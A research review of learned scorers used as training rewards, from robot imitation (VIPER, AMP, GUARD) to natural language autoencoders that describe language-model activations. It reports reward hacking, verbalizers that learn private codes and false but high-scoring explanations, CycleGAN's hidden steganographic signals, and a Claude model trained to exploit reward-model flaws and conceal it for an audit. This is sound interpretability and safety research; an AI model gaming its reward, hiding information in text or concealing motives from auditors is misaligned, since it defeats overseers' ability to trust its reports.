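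For a robot, the most probable video may show no movement at all. Suppose that when the robot is still, the model gives a 90% chance that the next frame will look the same. A moving arm could go several ways, so the model gives each next frame a probability of 30%. Standing still for 100 steps then earns a higher reward ($100\ln 0.9\approx-10.5$) than moving for 100 steps (about −120), even though the expert would stay still for that long in only about one in 38,000 attempts.

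The remedy is to match the expert's whole distribution of videos. If $q$ is the distribution of the policy's videos and $p$ is the model's, the divergence between them is

$$D(q\|p)=-\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)]-H(q),$$

so a policy that minimises it must maximise the average log-likelihood plus the entropy $H(q)$. In the example, the motionless policy always produces the same video. Its entropy is 0 and its divergence is 10.5. A policy that copies the expert exactly has a divergence of 0, because the variety of its videos makes up for the low probability of each one.

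Entropy over videos is hard to compute, so Escontrela and colleagues add an exploration bonus instead. One of the two bonuses they use is RND error, which is high for observations that are new to the policy. The reward is therefore highest for behaviour that is familiar to the video model but that the policy has rarely tried. Without a bonus, the policy's behaviour collapsed. Performance improved as they raised the bonus's weight towards that of the likelihood.

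They tested the method on 28 tasks without giving the policy any task reward. On 15 simulated control tasks, the policy performed almost as well as the expert, and on seven Atari games it came close to a policy trained on the game's points. On six robot-arm tasks, it did better than a policy trained on the true reward, which arrives only after a long series of correct actions.

VIPER sometimes rewarded robots for staying still. In the arm demonstrations, the robot accelerated slowly and neighbouring frames looked almost identical, so the video model gave high likelihood to a still arm, and the trained policies rarely moved. Using every fourth frame fixed this. In another test, Escontrela and colleagues replaced the video model with a network that predicts image features, and policies often settled into a stationary pose that the network scored highly.

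A different problem appeared in Pong. The expert had never conceded a point, so once the opponent scored, the scoreboard showed something absent from the training videos, and the policy played erratically. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model made play more stable. This looks more like a scorer giving noisy rewards on off-distribution inputs than like reward hacking.

Before training any policies, Escontrela and colleagues checked that expert videos received high rewards and random behaviour low ones. This check could not have revealed the problem with the motionless arm, because random actions move the arm.

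### Why adversarial imitation keeps updating its scorer

Adversarial imitation uses a co-trained scorer. A discriminator $D$ learns to output a number near 1 for the expert's motions and near 0 for the policy's, while the policy learns to raise that number for its own motions. A widely used version for simulated humanoids is Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), published in 2021. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, give its reward as $-\log(1-D(x))$. With equal amounts of expert and policy data, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs $p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$, where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are the densities of the expert's and the policy's motions. The reward is then

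$$-\log(1-D(x))=\log\left(1+\frac{p_E(x)}{p_\pi(x)}\right).$$

A motion therefore earns less reward the more often the policy makes it. Suppose the expert stands still 5% of the time. Standing still earns $\log 6\approx1.8$ when the policy does it 1% of the time, but only $\log1.05\approx0.05$ when the policy does nothing else. Under a frozen likelihood model, the reward for standing still would never fall.

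This protection lasts only while the updates continue. *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discriminator learns to separate the expert's motions only from the policy's current ones. Its output on other motions can be arbitrary, and each change to the policy may produce motions it has never trained on.

In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested discriminators that were no longer updated. They trained humanoids with AMP on two tasks, running to a goal and following steering commands, then froze the final discriminator from each task and used it to train a new policy on the other. The table shows how far the resulting motion was from human running data, measured by Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of motion features. A value of 1 is the distance between two samples of the human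 data.

| Motion reward added to the task reward | Goal reaching | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 193 |
| AMP, updated during training | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| AMP, frozen after the other task | 316 | 253 |
| Frozen diffusion model | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Frozen flow model | 5.4 | 4.0 |

All the policies completed the tasks about equally well. The frozen discriminator did no better than having no motion reward, and the results varied too much between the three seeds to show that it did worse. This may be reward hacking, but a discriminator that gave every motion roughly the same reward would have led to about the same result, and Cheng and colleagues do not report the frozen discriminator's scores.

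Updating the scorer causes its own problems. Diwan and colleagues paused an AMP policy while its discriminator kept training, and the rewards for the policy's motions varied widely. When they retrained the discriminator against a paused policy, it learned to separate the policy's motions from the expert's perfectly within 75 updates. A perfect discriminator gives all of the policy's motions the same low reward, so the policy can't use the reward to improve. In the VIPER experiments, AMP also did much worse on the control tasks when its expert videos covered all the tasks instead of one.

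### Scorers trained once and then frozen

Diwan and colleagues avoid these problems by training the scorer before the policy and then freezing it. Their method, NEAR, adds random noise to the expert's motions at 50 levels and learns an energy function for each level. Heavy noise spreads the data widely, so even motions very unlike the expert's earn more reward as they get closer to it. Light noise gives a more exact reward, but it is reliable only for motions already close to the expert's. Training starts with the heaviest noise and moves to a lighter level whenever the average reward has risen by a set percentage. If the reward falls far enough, training goes back a level.

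NEAR and AMP performed about equally on the larger datasets. Their average body position errors were both 0.51 metres on walking, and 0.62 for NEAR and 0.65 for AMP on running. AMP was more accurate on the other four motions, including a stiff "mummy" walk learned from a single clip (0.41 for AMP, 0.66 for NEAR). NEAR's rewards often dropped when the noise level changed late in training, so freezing the networks did not make the reward fully stable.

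Diwan and colleagues report no reward hacking, though some policies may have lost the motion they were meant to learn. On the mummy walk, NEAR's character averaged 0.33 metres per second, compared with the expert's 0.73. The standard deviation across five runs was 0.40, so in some runs the character probably barely moved. Policies also tended to settle on poor behaviour when the data contained the same movements in both directions. NEAR scores only pairs of successive states, so a policy could earn good scores on such data by rocking between two poses.

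The measurements came from the 20 highest-rewarded episodes out of several thousand. This makes both methods look better than they are, because it leaves out failures that the scorer rates low, but it would still show the failures that matter for reward hacking, which are those the scorer rates high.

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, use a frozen diffusion model to score short stretches of the policy's motion, rewarding low denoising error. They argue that adding noise makes the scorer more robust, because a strange motion with enough noise resembles the noisy motions the model was trained on. They also value being able to discard the motion data after training the model and reuse the scorer for many tasks. *ExpertGen* (2026) applies the same idea to robot actions. It describes averaging the denoising error over a fixed set of noise levels and converting it into a bounded reward.

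Cheng and colleagues use a flow model, another kind of generator that turns noise into data. At each step they take the last 0.2 seconds of the robot's motion, mix in noise, and use the frozen model to remove the noise. The output is usually a more natural version of what the robot was already doing. The policy's reward falls as its motion gets further from this version, so the reward is based on reconstruction error.

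In the table above, the frozen diffusion and flow models kept the motion close to the human data, with no sign of reward hacking. The Fréchet distance is a partly independent check because it uses human motion held out from training and a different formula, but it would miss any fault that the motion features don't capture.

Another experiment shows how far a policy can drift in behaviour the reward ignores. Cheng and colleagues trained a humanoid to reach goals in 14 walking styles. When they scored only the legs instead of the whole body, the robot still reached every goal, but the Fréchet distance of its upper body rose from 17 to 735, while that of its lower body rose only from 6 to 9.

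### Natural movement that fails the task

A humanoid can move naturally and still fail at its task. Mo and colleagues point out that motion models trained on a whole dataset score how plausible a movement is in general, not whether it suits the current situation. Cheng and colleagues measured this in a tennis task where a humanoid had to return balls to a target. The task reward for hitting was above zero only within about a tenth of a second of contact. They gave some of the scorers information about where, when and in which direction the robot should hit the ball.

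| Motion scorer | Balls struck, no ball information | Balls struck, with ball information | Fréchet distance, no ball information | Fréchet distance, with ball information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 8% | – | 311 | – |
| AMP | 3% | 59% | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Frozen diffusion model | 2% | 80% | 37.7 | 17.9 |
| Frozen flow model | 7% | 81% | 32.3 | 14.5 |

Without ball information, the scorers made the motion far more natural, but the robots hit no more balls than with the task reward alone. This can happen even if the scorers work correctly, because they rewarded the motions for being fairly close to human tennis. With ball information, a good swing at the wrong moment gets a low score, so the motion reward guides the robot through the preparation, which the task reward does not cover.

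Even then, some policies played almost only forehands. The flow model cleans up the policy's own motion, so if the robot plays a forehand when commanded to play a backhand, the cleaned-up version may also be a forehand, which keeps the reward high. Cheng and colleagues measured the imbalance between the two strokes on a scale from 0 (equally good) to 1 (only one stroke). The imbalance fell from 0.73 with the least noise to 0.24 with the most, because heavy noise hides more of the robot's own stroke and the model relies more on the command.

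Mo and colleagues instead learn which expert motions suit which situation. They train a small network on moments when the policy did better than expected, and use its scores to give more weight to the relevant demonstrations. The weighted demonstrations train a small add-on that adjusts the output of the general motion model, which is itself trained as before. Because part of the scorer now depends on the policy's behaviour, they add a second training objective that favours demonstrated motions over the policy's. Returns improved on all five tasks.

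Updating the scorer does not always prevent a robot from standing still. In *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk using only an imitation reward. When episodes began from states in the demonstration, AMP learned to walk at 0.48 metres per second. When they began from a fixed standing pose unlike the demonstration, the AMP policy stood almost motionless for all 500 steps, and its leg joints moved through less than 3% of the expert's range. It never fell in 1,024 test episodes, so a test that counted only falls would have given it a perfect score.

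The formula for AMP's reward suggests why. If none of the motions the policy tries resembles the expert's, $p_E$ and the reward are both close to 0 for all of them, so the policy gets no indication of how to improve. The reward is never negative and a fall ends the episode, so staying upright is safe. Zou and colleagues caution that their experiments don't establish this as the full cause.

They also tested a reward for matching an average of the expert frames that followed similar motion. These frames came from different phases of the stride, so forward and backward leg swings partly cancelled out. Averaging removed 87–90% of the leg speed, but the target body still moved forward at about 0.84 metres per second. The best-scoring motion was therefore a body gliding forward on almost motionless legs, which no robot can do. The policy stood still under both starting conditions.

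A diffusion model could have a similar weakness. Cheng and colleagues note that the model's best single-step guess at a clean motion is the average of all the motions that fit the noisy one. The humanoids they trained with a diffusion model still ran in a human-like way.

Zou and colleagues' own scorer compares the policy's current motions with the demonstration, and they refit it before every policy update. Starting from the standing pose, their policy walked at 0.34 metres per second and fell in 129 of the 1,024 episodes. All of these results come from one training seed and one walking clip. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for training such controllers, also warns that AMP is more likely to get stuck in poor solutions than methods that follow a particular clip, especially on fast, difficult motions.

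### GUARD turns a failure monitor into a reward

Robot engineers also use models of normal behaviour to detect failures. *GUARD* (Gupta, Wu et al., 2026) describes two recent monitors. FAIL-Detect fits a flow model to the observations in a policy's training data and needs no examples of failure. FIPER combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a measure of uncertainty about the policy's actions. After an alarm, existing systems mostly retry or move back towards familiar states, but *GUARD* argues that neither works for a robot hand manipulating an object. Its method instead uses the anomaly score to change the robot's actions before it reaches unfamiliar states.

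The main version uses FAIL-Detect's score. A flow model converts each observation $s$ into a list of numbers $z$, which follows a standard Gaussian distribution for the demonstrations. The anomaly score is $U(s)=\lVert z\rVert^2$. An action that leads to state $s'$ earns

$$r^U=-\frac{\log U(s')-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log U$ in episodes collected with the original policy. The task reward is −1 at each step until the robot succeeds and 0 while it is in a successful state. Gupta and colleagues standardise it in the same way and add the two rewards with equal weight.

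Standardising gives success a larger reward when it is rare. If 10% of the steps in the collected episodes were successful, the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, and each successful step receives a reward about 3.3 higher than an unsuccessful one. To match that, an unsuccessful state would need a $\log U$ about 3.3 standard deviations lower. If half the steps were successful, 2 standard deviations would be enough.

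The anomaly reward also has no upper limit, because halving the length of $z$ always adds $\log 4/\sigma$. For observations of 41 numbers, the size Gupta and colleagues used on a real robot hand, a standard Gaussian $z$ has a typical length of about 6.4 and is almost never close to 0. The reward is therefore highest for very unusual observations. A robot may be physically unable to produce them, and Gupta and colleagues don't report a robot exploiting the reward this way.

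The rewards do not steer the robot directly. Five value networks learn from them, so an action can receive a low value because it leads to unfamiliar states several steps later. GUARD combines the five estimates pessimistically:

$$L(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,Q_i(s,a)-0.5\,\text{std}_i\,Q_i(s,a).$$

The original policy is itself a flow model that turns noise into an action over ten small steps, and it stays frozen. At each of these steps, GUARD adds a push towards higher value:

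$$a_{k+\Delta}=a_k+\Delta\big[v(a_k,k;s)+\lambda\nabla L(s,\hat a_k)\big].$$

Here $v$ is the frozen policy's own direction and $\hat a_k$ is an estimate of the finished action. Gupta and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that the two terms have the same average size, then keep it fixed.

In the simulated tasks, the value networks first learned from 800 episodes of the frozen policy with random noise added to its actions. They then trained for 150 rounds, each with 24 new episodes of the steered policy. The anomaly scorer was not updated on the steered policy's behaviour.

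### GUARD in simulation

Gupta and colleagues tested GUARD on four tasks for a simulated hand, using three seeds and 100 test episodes. The middle column shows results with random noise added to the actions.

| Method | Average success | Average success with noise | Success on the door task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, no steering | 60% | 41% | 37% |
| Value networks trained on task reward alone | 66% | 50% | 21% |
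| Steering to reduce the immediate anomaly score | 72% | 52% | 52% |
| DynaGuide, which steers by predicted outcomes | 75% | 60% | 55% |
| GUARD | 96% | 80% | 95% |

Gupta and colleagues report no reward hacking. The simulator measures success directly, and the success rate was 96%, so few episodes could have looked normal while failing. The gain over the task reward alone was largest on the door task, where the task reward alone made the frozen policy worse.

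They then tried other anomaly scores on the door task. Success was 95% with the flow-based score, 91% with disagreement among dynamics models, 90% with an autoencoder's reconstruction error and 89% with RND. The errors of a single dynamics model gave 61%, still above the 21% from the task reward alone. Gupta and colleagues explain that prediction error mixes unfamiliarity with the model's inaccuracy. The moment a hand touches the door is probably hard to predict even in a normal episode, so this reward may have discouraged contact that the task requires. That would be the reverse of the noisy-TV problem, in which a policy learns to seek out unpredictable observations.

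Reconstruction error worked well even though Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies with low error. The autoencoder may still have had such low-error regions, but the steered policy may never have reached them, or may have earned less reward there than by completing the task.

### GUARD on a real hand

Gupta and colleagues trained GUARD entirely in simulation, then tested it on a physical four-fingered robot hand holding a screwdriver. The hand had to rotate the screwdriver continuously, or turn it upright with the palm facing down or up. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

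| Task | Success, frozen policy | Success, GUARD | Drops, frozen policy | Drops, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 20% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Upright, palm down | 70% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| Upright, palm up | 30% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

With the palm up, successes fell from six to two. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time, so the evidence of harm is weak. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless treat the drop as a real failure and attribute it to inaccurate simulation of contact. On the real hand, the screwdriver often rotated sharply partway through, which rarely happened in simulation. They suggest the value networks had therefore not learned to anticipate or correct for this rotation. On their account, the value networks failed on inputs outside their training distribution, which is different from a policy learning to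 exploit the anomaly score.

The published measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. Gupta and colleagues used an independent score, RND error, to check whether GUARD kept the robot in familiar states. In simulation, the average error was 38.5 for the frozen policy and 3.2 for GUARD. But they calculated it only on successful episodes, so it excludes any episode in which the robot reached a state that looked normal but failed the task.

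This matters little for the simulated tasks without noise, where GUARD rarely failed, but much more for the palm-up task, where 18 of the 20 trials failed and the reported RND error describes only the other two. High RND error with low $U$ in the failed trials would suggest that the flow-based score was missing unfamiliar states. If both were low, the robot was failing in states that both methods scored as normal.

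In simulation, too, a higher success rate came with less familiar behaviour. On the object-moving task with noisy actions, GUARD succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 45% for the frozen policy, but the average RND error on its successful episodes was 62, compared with 25. Results varied widely between seeds, but GUARD evidently didn't need low RND error to succeed.

### Which safeguards the experiments tested

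The task reward probably reduced the incentive to look normal without succeeding, but Gupta and colleagues never tested GUARD without it. Their comparison with task reward alone shows that adding the anomaly score helps, not that the score would be safe by itself. The closest evidence comes from the method that steers to reduce the immediate anomaly score, which raised success from 60% to 72% without a task reward. That method ignores later states and collected no new episodes, so it searched less hard than GUARD for behaviour with a low anomaly score.

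They tested fresh interaction on the hammer task. Value networks trained only on episodes from the frozen policy performed clearly worse, and most of the improvement came from the later rounds. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, fresh episodes can correct a value network that overrates an action, but they can't correct the anomaly scorer in the same way. If a bad state has a low $U$, the policy receives the same high anomaly reward each time it visits that state.

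The frozen policy and the pessimistic average may also have helped, but no experiment tested the method without either one. The frozen policy pulls actions towards those in the demonstrations, which limits how far steering can go. The pessimistic average lowers the value of actions on which the five networks disagree, but it doesn't help when they make the same mistake. In Bakshi and Bose's planner, a similar ensemble made a large difference in only one of four cases.

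A more direct test would be to train the value networks on the anomaly reward alone, with and without pessimism, and record $U$, task success and an independent score in every episode. If $U$ kept falling and task success also fell, the policy would be exploiting the anomaly score.

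## Reconstruction as the reward for explaining a language model's activations

Gupta and colleagues could compare their anomaly reward with task success, because the simulator recorded whether the robot had finished. Researchers who describe a language model's activations in English usually have no such record to check their descriptions against. An activation is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for a token (a word or piece of a word). Activations contain the information that the model uses to continue the text, such as the topic or a planned rhyme, but people can't read them directly.

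*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic in May, introduced a method that scores explanations by reconstruction instead of comparing them with known correct answers. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The goal is a description that people can understand and that is true of the activation, but the reward measures neither property directly.

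An ordinary autoencoder's score can fail because the network also reconstructs some inputs far from its training data. In this method, the policy can't search for such inputs because a separate, frozen model produces the activations. The policy controls only the text used to reconstruct the activations, so any exploit has to appear in that text.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study, the target model. The verbalizer $V$ is the policy. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation $h$ inserted where one token's input would normally go, and it writes four or five short snippets of text, $z$. The reconstructor $R$ is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It reads the text, and a learned linear map with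 an offset turns its final state into an estimate of $h$. Both parts train to lower the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where every activation has first been scaled to length 1. To judge a trained pair, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this loss with $\mathcal L_0$, the loss from guessing the average activation $\bar h$ every time. The share of $\mathcal L_0$ that the pair removes is called the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

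$$\text{FVE}=\frac{\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L}{\mathcal L_0},\qquad \mathcal L_0=\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2.$$

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average.

Gradients cannot pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions $z$ of each activation $h$, each description receives a reward of $-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$, and training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor $R$ is trained by ordinary regression on the same descriptions.

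The reconstructor is a fixed scorer within each training step, but it is updated after every step, so over a whole run it is trained alongside the verbalizer. It learns to decode whatever the verbalizer already writes, so its updates raise the reward for patterns the verbalizer already produces, good or bad. Updates have the opposite effect in adversarial imitation, where the discriminator learns to give less reward to whatever the policy does too often.

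Training was unstable when the verbalizer and reconstructor started as plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer had never received an activation as an input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first cut text snippets off at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarize the features a language model would be using there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

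Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. During this stage a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version $V_0$, so that, apart from some reshaping of the reward, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big]-\beta\,D\big(V(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty preserves the style of the summaries but does much less to keep them true, since a sentence with the wrong name can be as fluent as one with the right name.

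### Why low error does not require true text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the reconstruction loss requires the text to be readable, or even to have any connection in meaning with the activation. A short argument shows why. Suppose that a codebook $\pi$ swaps texts one for one, so that a description of a passage about dogs becomes a description of a baking recipe. If the verbalizer writes $\pi(z)$ wherever it would have written $z$, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading, then

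$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big)=R(z),$$

and every reconstruction is the same as before. The loss can't distinguish the honest pair from the coded one. Only the warm start and the KL penalty favour the ordinary meanings of words.

The verbalizer can also get a higher reward for a false description without using an elaborate code. When the original and reconstructed activations both have length 1, the squared error is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a text mentions a man called Mike, but the activation holds only a rough trace of the name. The reconstructor might turn the true but vague phrase "a man's name" into a vector with a cosine of 0.7 to the original, and the false name "James" into one with a cosine of 0.8. The rewards are then −0.6 and −0.4, so training favours the false name. If the verbalizer then writes "James" for many similar names, the reconstructor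 learns to turn "James" into the average of their activations, and the error falls further.

Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar method and also found text of this kind. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), an activation from a story about Alice giving apples to Bob produced a description in which Sarah gives away marbles. Yet the descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. When Chalnev turned 1,000 of them back into vectors, the nearest original activation was the correct one 95.7% of the time.

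The most extreme failures came from Anthropic's early experiments without a warm start. In some of those runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen this since adding the warm start, but they think enough further optimisation would probably produce text that only the reconstructor can decode.

### Hidden signals in CycleGAN's maps

Reconstruction losses had produced hidden codes in images years earlier. CycleGAN is a method for translating one kind of image into another without matched examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map, another, $G$, turns the map back into a photograph, and part of the loss is the difference between $G(F(x))$ and $x$.

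The rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, and many photographs fit the same map. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in the areas that had looked empty. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the rebuilt photographs almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

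Two details carry over to language models. First, CycleGAN's training also included a discriminator that penalised unrealistic maps, but the hidden pattern was too faint to make the maps look unrealistic. A KL penalty on writing style could miss a code in the same way. Second, the two networks cooperated. As training went on, ever smaller changes to a map could make $G$ produce a chosen photograph, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to the kind of signal $F$ was sending.

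### Tests for private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting finished explanations and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictory statements or compressing the text to two or three sentences caused large drops, but those changes also remove information. The results are good evidence against codes in word order, punctuation or odd phrasing, but weaker evidence against codes made of false claims, because a careful paraphrase keeps those claims.

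In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested for false claims directly, using small models and texts generated from templates so that the truth of every claim was known. The test replaces one claim in an explanation with a false one, or with a different false one if the claim is already false. If the reconstruction gets worse, it depended on the original claim. In all five runs of standard training, the pair developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet read at that point in the text, so the activation could not have contained it.

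Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the pair's outputs. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still helped the new reconstructor, so the drop wasn't just due to worse reading. A separate reconstructor therefore provides a useful independent score, because it should be able to use text with an ordinary meaning, as any competent reader would, but not a private code it never learned.

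Dingeto found a different problem in a verbalizer that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its explanations allowed good reconstruction, but changing a single specific claim made a detectable difference only about 2% of the time. Dingeto notes that the test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Most of the missing details could not be recovered from the activation. The warm start may have taught the verbalizer to invent them, since Claude's summaries quote the source text whether or not the activation contains the quoted words.

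An experiment on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, suggests that invented details matter more in combination. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations had no support in the source text. Replacing all of them with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, whereas rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. This is compatible with the earlier result if an explanation repeats the same hint in several places, because changing one claim then leaves the hint intact elsewhere.

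### A verbalizer that started with false statements

The warm start is supposed to give words their ordinary meanings. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. They warm-started one verbalizer on normal summaries and another on summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false but related to the text. For a snippet advertising a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, the false summary placed the craft's origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. A judge model then scored the claims in the verbalizers' explanations of 1,000 new texts. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, and the judge gave partial credit for partly true claims.

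| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer that started with false statements eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal verbalizer, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. A user who looked only at the FVE would have judged the two to be about equally good. The normal verbalizer became less truthful as its reconstruction improved.

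The reward did remove text that carried no information. In another run, every summary ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence but dropped it within 100 training steps, probably because it took up limited space without describing the activation. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, only 2 of 1,000 final explanations mentioned the city. Reinforcement learning can still favor a false statement if it helps the reconstructor.

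The false summaries could help reconstruction in two ways. First, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie, and the last word matters a lot. A verbalizer trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims were related to the truth in regular ways, as in the textile example, and a reconstructor can learn these patterns. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger verbalizers.

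### Confabulation and useful information

Researchers call false or unsupported claims in these explanations confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked it in verbalizers for three Anthropic models and found that its rate was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. For the largest model, Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

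The flat rate of false claims surprised the researchers, because deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which should push training towards true claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the same experiment shows why the rate stayed flat. Deleting a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim. If the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, true claims help more on average because they are usually the closest, but related false claims help too. The verbalizer can therefore improve reconstruction by making its false claims closer in meaning to the text, without making fewer of them.

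Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the share of text they occupied rose by up to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and a "confabulation index". Half of that index is based on writing defects, such as unfinished or repetitive sentences, so the correlations overstate how closely false claims alone follow reconstruction.

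The amount of useful information in the explanations rose over the same period. Lek and colleagues measured it with pairs of similar texts that have different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge predicted who lent the book from the explanation alone. The score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave the right answer with the correct explanation, divided by the probability it gave that answer with the other text's explanation. An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero. The average score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. The correct explanation therefore typically made the right answer about two or three times as probable at first, and three to eleven times as probable later.

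The difference between flat and rising confabulation may come from the target models, the judges or the length of training. Lek and colleagues also scored four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models, and more than 75% of each one's claims lacked support. But they scored only the finished versions, so these results don't show whether the rate rose during training. Both groups found that the writing got worse during training. Anthropic's informal tests suggest that this depends partly on small choices in the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally based the reward on a logarithm of the error, and when they removed the logarithm, the writing was much better at the same FVE.

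Even so, the explanations can help an investigator. Anthropic tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit known flaws in the scorers used to train language models, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded only 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. In a real investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

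Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) show in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that, in one setting, the verbalizer does more than guess the surrounding text and reason from it. They used models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and gave models with different secrets the same prompts, none of which contained the words. The explanations named a model's own secret at 12–25% of token positions and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's. This recovered the secret for most of the models, and reinforcement learning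 on such differences improved the results on models left out of training.

These successes are possible despite frequent confabulation because an investigator can combine many explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and they advise users to look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. An investigator who does this treats the verbalizer's explanations as hypotheses, so a false detail wastes some of the investigator's time.

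### Adding a fact check to the reward

The most direct fix is to reward true claims. One researcher added a second term to the Qwen3.6-27B verbalizer's reward, equal to the share of names, numbers and similar specifics in an explanation that also appear in the source text. If an explanation mentions Jake and the number 17 but the text contains only Jake, the term is 0.5.

Over 800 further training steps, the average share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 on texts not used in training, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. So on this model, the false specifics were unnecessary for reconstruction, and the verbalizer could replace many of them with true ones without lowering the FVE. Ten judge models chose the fact-checked explanations in 83.6% of comparisons. They had shown no clear preference between explanations from before and after the original reinforcement learning, choosing the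 later ones 54.5% of the time.

The fact check is a new proxy. An explanation with four correct names and six wrong ones scores 0.4, and the verbalizer could raise that to 1 by correcting the six, deleting them, or deleting everything except one correct name. Exact matching also doesn't test how the matched terms relate, so "Jake is 17" and "Jake scored 17 goals" earn the same score. The check rewards agreement with the source text, which the user already has, so a verbalizer that quoted the text perfectly would pass without revealing anything about what the target model was doing with it. The judges' votes were not part of the reward, so their preferences are some evidence that cruder exploits did not dominate.

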